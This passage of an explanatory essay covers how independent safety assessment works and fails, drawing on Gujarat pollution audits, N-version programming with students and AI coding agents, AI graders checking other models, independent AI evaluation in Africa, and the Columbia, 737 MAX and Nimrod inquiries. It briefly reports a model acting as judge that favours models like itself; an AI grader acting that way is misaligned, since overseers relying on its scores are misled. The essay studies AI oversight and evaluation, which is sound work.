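- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these repeats earned more.

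The researchers also repeated readings at some of the other factories and found that the old system worked badly. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The chatbot's 99.05% is a similar result, just inside the requirement of 99%. In Gujarat, the auditors made the measurements fit the standard, so no one had to reword it.

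Across all pollutants, auditors under the old terms reported readings as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the repeat readings justified. Under the new terms, the gap was about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new ones. So the improvement didn't come merely from recruiting more honest firms.

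The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new terms than at those in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it seems to have come from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group make the effect look larger. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

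Because each factory under the new terms got the whole package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, whoever paid the fee. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take samples would have a reason to make up the results. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy. But every auditor under the new terms became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

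The trial is good evidence that assessors favor whoever hires them and that changing the terms on which they work can largely correct this. How far the result applies to AI depends partly on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these factories in the year before the trial, so factory owners had reason to fear an honest report. METR can't impose any such penalty on an AI company.

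AI companies also choose their own assessors, and Anthropic is paying Accenture. To copy Gujarat, the companies could pay into a common fund. An outside body could then choose each model's assessor by lot and have a second assessor repeat a fifth of the tests. Choosing by lot would work less well with only a handful of qualified organisations. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

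A standard is harder to recheck than a smoke reading because no instrument can measure what the right pass mark was. A company could still recheck how people apply the standard. If the clinicians rule that 51 conversations are ambiguous, a second panel could judge a random ten of them, mixed with ten that the clinicians kept, without knowing the first panel's rulings.

### False reports and biased judgement

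Many of Gujarat's auditors probably knew they were reporting false numbers, since the price of an audit was often too low to pay for collecting real ones. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, people believe what they report. An auditor judging whether a company has valued its property fairly, or an assessor judging whether a chatbot's reply was good enough, can favour the client without noticing.

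Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiments on lawsuits support part of this, since even a briefly held role biased people's predictions. The change in Gujarat shows that an audit firm's bias isn't fixed. But reading a pollution meter takes little judgement, so the trial can't show that better terms would remove a bias auditors don't know they have.

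Credit raters make judgements more like those of AI assessors. According to Duflo and colleagues, a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that rated the same complex securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. Another 2011 study, by Strobl and Xia, compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose. Neither study assigned roles at random, so the teams and agencies may have differed in other ways. But the studies suggest that business interests can influence people whose work is mostly judgement.

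### Programs written apart that failed together

Some engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The case for this method, called N-version programming, assumes that the versions fail independently, so that two of them rarely go wrong on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran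 all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. Given how often each version failed, independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

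All the common faults in the first analysis turned up at both universities, so they didn't come from students copying one another within a single university. One fault arose in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Four others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

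Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another possibility is that programmers also make many individual mistakes but catch more of those in testing, which leaves the shared ones. If so, a chatbot that its builders have tested for months may have few faults left except those that other people would also overlook.

The experiment used a single problem, most of the programmers were students with little work experience, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless.

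### How much a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a chatbot's builders and its standard-setters each list the ways it could harm someone, and each group misses any given hazard with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, both groups miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, where the second term is the correlation multiplied by the variance of a miss (0.1 × 0.9). Out of 1,000 hazards, both groups would miss an average of 10 in the first case and 55 in the second. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured this correlation for standard-setters and builders.

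| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups find the hazard | 810 | 855 |
| Only one group finds it | 180 | 90 |
| Neither group finds it | 10 | 55 |

The second group is still worth having when mistakes are correlated, since the builders alone would have missed 100 hazards. More than five times as many hazards were missed by both groups in the right-hand column, but the two lists also agree more there, so a manager comparing them could easily conclude that they are more complete.

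Independence from the builders can also matter more than skill. A less skilled group that misses 30% of hazards, but whose mistakes are independent of the builders', would leave only 3% that both miss. An independent group could miss 55% and still do as well as the skilled group whose mistakes are correlated with the builders'. A company choosing people to set its ethical standards might therefore do better with crisis-line volunteers who know nothing about language models than with excellent engineers from another AI company.

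Measuring how strongly two groups' failures are correlated requires many failures, and the most serious hazards produce too few. Knight and Leveson needed a million test cases to find 1,255 in which more than one version of a program failed. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability required of software whose failure could kill people. An AI company could estimate how often two groups overlook the same rude reply, but it would have too few failures to estimate how often they overlook the same route to a biological weapon.

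### AI models as programmers and checkers

An AI company that uses several AI models to avoid the blind spots people share may find that the models share blind spots too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original requirements to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. In the million further cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

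Voting still reduced failures. A single version failed on 387 cases on average, and a group of three failed on 131. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed, though this may be partly because some groups contained two flawless versions, which can always outvote the third.

Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to parts of the requirements that were ambiguous or especially hard. Knight and Leveson, who had used the same document, thought that none of the common faults they examined came from ambiguity or any other defect in it. The disagreement matters for AI standards because separate groups usually work from the same text. If everyone reads "mentions a suicide plan" as meaning an explicit statement, the builders will train for explicit statements, the assessors will test for them, and both groups will miss the user who asks how many tablets are in a packet.

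In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each wrote programs for 224 problems. The researchers checked whether two programs failed independently by comparing the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. For example, if each program fails 10 of 100 tests, they should share one failure on average. If they share six, their failures are correlated. Some tests are harder than others, which produces shared failures even between very different programs, so the researchers analysed ordinary tests and unusual cases separately.

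Majority voting among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain. Using different models therefore helps, but their failures are still far from independent. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the faults by hand and found that programs that failed on different tests often had the same fault, so counting shared failures can underestimate how many faults two programs share.

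These experiments compare one programmer with another, but a company that has one AI model check another's work needs to know whether the checker misses the builder's mistakes. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software that AI models write, protect and attack in tests, and argues that models share blind spots if they share such things as training data, an ancestor model or a developer. Under standards such as IEEE's, groups count as independent if they have separate methods, management and budgets, but two organisations can meet those standards in full while using the same model.

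Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property that someone has to measure for each pair of builder and checker. The tester plants flaws that the builder didn't create and records how often the checker misses them, then records how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws. If the checker misses 10% of the planted flaws but 55% of the builder's, the ratio of the second rate to the first is 5.5, the same as the ratio of 5.5% to 1% in the hazard example. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker are independent. The ratio can fall below 1 if the checker is especially good where the builder is weak.

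The chatbot company could use this method on an AI model that grades the chatbot's replies. Clinicians would write bad replies and look for bad ones among the chatbot's own, and the company would compare what share of each the grader caught. The clinicians' bad replies would need to be as subtle as the chatbot's, or the grader's errors would look correlated with the chatbot's only because the clinicians' bad replies were easier to spot. The clinicians would also have to find the chatbot's bad replies without the grader's help, which is the expensive work the grader was supposed to save.

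Ghanem hypothesises that a builder, a defender and a tester based on the same model will fail together, but he reports no new experiment. He cites Goel and colleagues, who found that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. If this trend continues, replacing a weak AI grader with a better one could make grading more accurate but less independent.

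Ghanem doesn't assume that people are independent of machines either. In a study he cites, people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced less secure programs and were more likely to think them secure. A model that checks a program against a specification can't determine whether the specification itself is right. He leaves that decision to a person outside the team that builds or runs the models.

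### Who controls the tests

An assessor with its own opinions and blind spots may still depend on someone else for the means to run a test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power, data, money or access to the model. The evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue testing over time.

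The researchers applied this definition to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Three of the researchers, working separately from published documents, classified who designed each evaluation and who controlled its resources, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Only two projects were highly independent, and in both the African team controlled the design and the resources. One of them, SAfriSenti, had no outside funding and used a university's own hardware and some rented computing. Teams that designed their evaluation but depended on others for resources were at most partly independent. For instance, the team behind the Uhura benchmark tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI.

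Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the definitions. If independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, a team that can't do so without help will automatically score lower. The study also records who had authority, not whether anyone changed a finding to please a supplier. Uhura's researchers may have reported the same findings they would have if they had paid for the access themselves.

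Adan and colleagues then examined three joint tests by government AI safety institutes to see whether a lack of money alone explained the pattern. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models, and the scoring used the lead institutes' methods. Canada, a much richer country, had no recorded role in running models in any of the three tests, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

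Automated scoring of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute could work in Kiswahili but didn't control the scoring method, so the people best placed to notice scoring mistakes had little power to correct them. A chatbot company would create the same problem if it asked clinicians to write the test conversations and then scored the replies with software written by the builders.

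Researchers using different definitions can reach different verdicts on the same group.

| Source | What counts as independence | How to measure it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | The report matches reality whatever the client wants | Repeat a random sample of the readings | An error that the auditor and the person repeating the reading both make |
| Knight and Leveson | Versions fail together no more often than chance predicts | Run them all on the same cases | Mistakes in the requirements themselves |
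| Ghanem | The checker misses the builder's flaws no more often than other flaws | Compare its miss rates on the two | Pressure on the checker to keep quiet |
| Adan and colleagues | Evaluators can choose, run, publish and repeat tests | Classify who controls the design and resources | Blind spots shared with the developer |

An assessor that has a secure budget and its own computers but grades every reply with the chatbot company's own model might do well under Adan and colleagues' definition and badly under Ghanem's. A university clinic that relies on the company's free credits might do the reverse.

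### What isolation costs

Keeping the groups apart is the simplest protection against influence, but it doesn't reduce correlated error. The students in the 1986 experiment were told not to talk to one another, and they still made the same mistakes. To reduce correlated error, a company has to choose people who know different things and work in different ways.

Isolation can also make the standard worse, because the builders know things that the standard-setters need to know. The standard-setters might require the chatbot to follow up on a suicide plan that a user mentioned last week, without knowing that it keeps no record of earlier conversations. They might also leave out a safeguard because they wrongly assume it is impossible. A builder could quickly correct either mistake, but could also persuade the standard-setters, over a longer and friendly conversation, that 99% is unrealistic.

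Knight and Leveson let their programmers ask about the requirements only by e-mail, and if a question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. The chatbot company could handle technical questions in the same way and keep the dated messages, so that an assessor could later see what the builders had told the standard-setters. One risk is that a wrong answer sent to everyone would lead them all to make the same mistake.

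When people exchange views may matter more than whether they do. Ghanem wants human reviewers to record their own judgement before they see a machine's, and he cites an experiment in which a similar rule made people rely less on the machine. He treats the rule's effect on independence as untested. Standard-setters could likewise write down a list of hazards and a provisional pass mark before they meet the builders, then revise both afterwards and keep the originals. If the pass mark falls from 99% to 95% after the meeting, an outsider can ask which technical fact justified the change.

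## Inquiries into independent safety authority in aviation and spaceflight

Investigators of fatal accidents can often read the minutes, e-mails and slides from the meetings in which an organisation relaxed a standard, which outsiders rarely see. Official inquiries followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, a British military Nimrod in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. All of them examined who was responsible for safety and what other pressures those people were under.

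Inquiries are case reports, not experiments, and nobody holds an inquiry into a programme that never had an accident, even if its managers controlled both the schedule and the safety requirements. Suppose managers control both in 80% of programmes and this makes no difference to safety. Three accidents picked at random would still all come from such programmes about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%).

Investigators also write with hindsight, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) draws on more than 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews, but the Board wrote it knowing which of the shuttle's many problems had been fatal. Its members heard from an expert on hindsight bias, and they admit that they recognised some of NASA's blind spots "in hindsight".

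### How foam strikes became acceptable

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the heat protection on the left wing.

The shuttle's design requirements allowed no debris to come off the critical part of the tank, apart from normal wear caused by heat. The designers therefore made the shuttle's heat protection to withstand only tiny impacts. But debris hit Columbia on its first flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, photographs from 79 missions show foam coming off in 65 of them.

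Managers left the requirement as it was and changed how they classified the flights that broke it. At first they recorded a large loss of foam as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant someone had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove it wasn't dangerous. After a big piece came off in 1983, they closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, although no fix to the foam appears in the records. In 1992 one office closed another anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while a second office decided that the same loss of foam wasn't a safety issue.

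Under NASA's own definition, the cause of an accepted risk had to be unlikely to recur, but foam kept coming off. Managers used the term "in-family" for a problem they had seen before and believed they understood. The shuttle programme could approve a result outside the permitted limits as in-family if it had happened before, so each breach that ended in a safe landing made the next one easier to accept.

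In October 2002 foam came off the left bipod ramp, a part of the tank near its attachment to the shuttle, and hit a booster rocket. Specialists who had studied the photographs recommended recording this as an anomaly. A committee chaired by the shuttle programme manager decided against it and asked the tank's managers to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. The deadline was later extended until after Columbia's flight. The board thought pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time had probably influenced the decision.

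At the review before the next launch, the tank's project manager argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that the ramp's design hadn't changed. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam wouldn't come off the same area. The office left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about, and it treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although only the left one ever had.

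The board found seven foam losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with good enough photographs, or about 10%. Three of these were not known in October 2002, because one happened on Columbia's last flight and NASA missed the other two until the board asked for a search. From the other four, the safety office could have estimated a 94% chance of no foam loss. Its figure of 99% made the risk look between five and six times smaller.

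The chatbot's builders similarly improved their score by choosing which cases to count. But at NASA the convenient number came from a safety office rather than the people who made the tank, so having a separate office didn't ensure that the number was calculated more sceptically.

When foam hit Columbia during its last launch, engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit so they could look for damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures they needed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a good safety organisation would have made the managers prove that the shuttle was safe.

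### Waivers and the people who grant them

The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed when a system doesn't meet a requirement. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's critical items list had 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

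NASA granted a waiver when it couldn't redesign or replace a part, so many waivers may have been reasonable. The danger is that people approve them one at a time and nobody considers the total. Suppose each of the 3,233 waived items has a 1 in 100,000 chance (an invented figure) of failing on any flight, and that the failures are independent. An engineer looking at one item would probably accept that risk, but at least one item would fail on about one flight in 31. The board found that no one in the programme's management was responsible for a combined estimate of the risks across the shuttle's major systems.

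The board quotes a 1988 review that found few consistent criteria for granting waivers. According to the review, the reasons for keeping critical items "appear biased toward proving that the design is 'safe'" and sometimes ignored significant evidence that it was not. Kunda describes the same tendency in people who want to reach a particular conclusion. Waivers require a written justification, but people can write one for almost anything they have already decided to do.

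NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to object because the programme paid for their work and decided how much of it to buy. One safety manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities. The commission on the 1986 Challenger accident had already recommended an independent safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters, but didn't give it that authority or make the safety staff elsewhere financially independent.

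After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body allowed to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

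The board's positive examples included the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which began after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear ships, which operate under a similar separation, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

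The board chose these programmes because they had succeeded, which introduces selection bias. The programmes also had strict training, stable budgets and a habit of encouraging dissent, any of which could explain their record. The board reported that launches checked by the independent Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But those figures seem to come from the corporation itself, and the two groups of launches may have used different rockets.

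### NASA's two versions of technical authority

NASA first gave the authority to individual experts. The Administrator, who heads the agency, delegated it to the chief engineer, who passed it on to specialists called warrant holders. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that the chief engineer had appointed 44 by May 2005, each an expert in a spacecraft system or in a field such as thermal analysis. Warrant holders didn't report to programme managers, and a central fund paid for their work. On matters of human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

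This version didn't last long. In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments at NASA's centres. He described a division of work that closely matches the one between standard-setters, builders and assessors. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety office certifies that the manager has complied.

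The change gave responsibility to established departments, which are harder to bypass than one expert and don't lose their authority when someone retires. But many of the engineers in those departments also work on the projects whose requirements they control. In IEEE's terms, NASA kept the managerial independence and gave up some of the technical independence. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* says the new arrangement implements the board's recommendation. The arrangement keeps the separate chain of command, but the board had described a single body with the sole right to grant waivers, and NASA did not create one.

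The two chains of command also meet at the top. In *The Role of Governance*, an essay he wrote as Administrator, Griffin gives the example of shuttle mission STS-121. Programme managers had decided to launch, but officials in the other chain appealed because they worried about foam coming off another part of the tank. The dispute went up to Griffin, who considered this a success because a decision of that size deserved attention from the agency's leaders.

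It was an improvement on Columbia, when the engineers' worries didn't reach the managers running the mission. But Griffin's essay also lists finishing NASA's commitments to the space station and retiring the shuttle by 2010 among his goals, so he settled the dispute while responsible for both the schedule and safety. Someone eventually has to weigh the two, and separation can at least ensure that this person hears both arguments. An AI company's chief executive would be in the same position if standard-setters and builders both appealed to them.

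There is little evidence on how well either version worked. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reports that in August 2005, seven of the 26 members of a group that monitored NASA's return to flight criticised the agency for poor leadership and declining engineering rigour. They were judging the management of the shuttle programme in general, not the technical authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues) uses a computer model to analyse the risks of the first version, but a model can show only what might go wrong under its own assumptions.

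NASA reviewed its technical authority arrangement in 2018, and a council of managers decided to keep both the structure and its independent funding (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (Leitner, 2023) describes three kinds of technical authority in 2023, for engineering, safety and health. Staff could still take a serious disagreement to the Administrator. That the arrangement has lasted suggests NASA's managers find it workable, but doesn't show that it prevents accidents.

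The shuttle's later safety record can't settle the question either. After Columbia, it flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. It had lost two crews in its first 113 missions, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%.

### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an organisation outside Boeing, set the requirements for the 737 MAX. The FAA decides whether an airliner is safe enough to carry passengers, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid the salaries of these "authorized representatives" while they did certification work for the FAA.

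The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that pressure to produce the aircraft had endangered safety. It also found that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about MCAS and concealed crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that the authorized representatives had an inherent conflict of interest. The final report, quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by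 the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it lacks the political independence of an accident board, but the deaths and the system of delegation are not in dispute.

Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than a government official could, and a regulator that repeated all their work would need almost as many staff. But it also makes the regulator depend on the company to say which parts of the design need attention. If the FAA didn't fully understand a system, Boeing didn't have to persuade it to weaken a rule that applied to that system.

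The chatbot company could cause the same problem even with an honest outside regulator and a fixed requirement of 99%, by not mentioning that the chatbot keeps no record of earlier conversations. An outside standard-setter therefore needs a right to information and people who can tell when some of it is missing.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and prohibits managers from interfering with their work for the agency. An expert panel created under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the work, reducing opportunities for retaliation. The panel still saw a risk because the company could affect the employees' pay and layoff ranking. A rule against interference helps with open pressure, but an engineer who expects a smaller pay rise may soften a finding without being asked.

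### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The people who write it are supposed to look for everything that could go wrong and show how they have dealt with it. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in Britain, said that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

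The British air force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

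The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His 2009 review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise.

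This is the clearest example of post-hoc rationalisation in the three inquiries. The people writing the safety case had already concluded that the aircraft was safe, for reasons unrelated to the analysis they were supposed to carry out, and they produced the analysis to support that conclusion. They probably would have kept the conclusion even if one of the arguments in the document had failed, which is the test Schwitzgebel and Ellis would apply.

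They weren't necessarily hiding anything. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, though weaker than it sounds, and it could have led people with no stake in the aircraft to make the same mistake. A fleet with a fault that destroys an aircraft once every 30 years on average still has about a 37% chance of flying for 30 years without such an accident. The risk can also rise as aircraft age or take on new work. NASA's managers relied on the same kind of evidence when they cited 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam.

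Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He had the benefit of hindsight, but in a later speech, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that the safety case had missed obvious risks and that outsourcing it had produced a large amount of paper.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80 of them, including 18 only in principle. It formed a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. One of the four recommendations it rejected was to rename safety cases "risk cases", according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The new name wouldn't have made anyone more careful by itself, but asking people to make a case for safety gives them what Kunda calls a directional goal, while asking for a case about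 risk at least leaves the answer open.

The same difficulty could affect AI companies that replace fixed thresholds with written arguments for safety, as Anthropic now recommends. A company that has already chosen a launch date might ask its staff to explain why the model is safe. It would do better to have someone else argue that the model is dangerous, and to write down beforehand what evidence would stop the launch.

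### Who set the requirements, paid for the checks and understood the system

The three inquiries describe different ways that separation failed. The shuttle programme controlled its own requirements, Boeing's staff helped to check compliance with FAA requirements, and the people responsible for the Nimrod wrote the argument that it was safe. The table also includes NASA's arrangement after 2006.

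| | Shuttle before 2003 | NASA after 2006 | Boeing 737 MAX | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who set the requirements** | The shuttle programme | Engineers outside the programme's chain of command set the safety requirements | The US government | The defence ministry |
| **Who could waive them** | The shuttle programme | Technical authorities, with appeals up to the Administrator | The FAA | The ministry, but a document saying the aircraft was safe made a waiver seem unnecessary |
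| **Who paid for the checks** | The shuttle programme bought them from NASA's centres | A budget independent of the programme | Boeing paid the employees who did much of the checking | The ministry, which outsourced the work |
| **Who held the technical knowledge** | The programme and its contractors | Engineering departments that also work on projects | Boeing | BAE Systems and the ministry's project team |

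The Nimrod case weakens the idea that a customer sets good standards because it suffers when the product fails. The ministry's own aircrew were at risk, but the project team managing the safety case was not, and it helped to write a poor one. Hiring an independent adviser didn't solve the problem either, which fits the evidence from Gujarat that how well outside checks work depends on the terms under which the checkers work.

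Control over waivers mattered most in the shuttle case, because NASA had a clear requirement and kept flying without meeting it. AI companies can do the same without calling it a waiver. OpenAI, for instance, has an exception that lets it permit itself to use weaker safeguards when competitors are careless. A company could make such permissions safer by having someone outside the project grant them, giving each one an expiry date and publishing how many are in force. When one expired, the builders would have to meet the requirement or ask again, and the person deciding would see how many times they had asked before.

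Even someone with full control over waivers needs a way to check the builders' claims. In all three cases, the people who built or ran the vehicles had most of the technical knowledge. The Columbia board therefore ran its own tests of how well the shuttle's wing panels could withstand an impact, and pointed out that NASA's safety experts should have had the authority to do the same before the accident. The people who set the chatbot's standards would need enough money and access to run their own test conversations, including ones the builders hadn't thought of or would prefer not to try.
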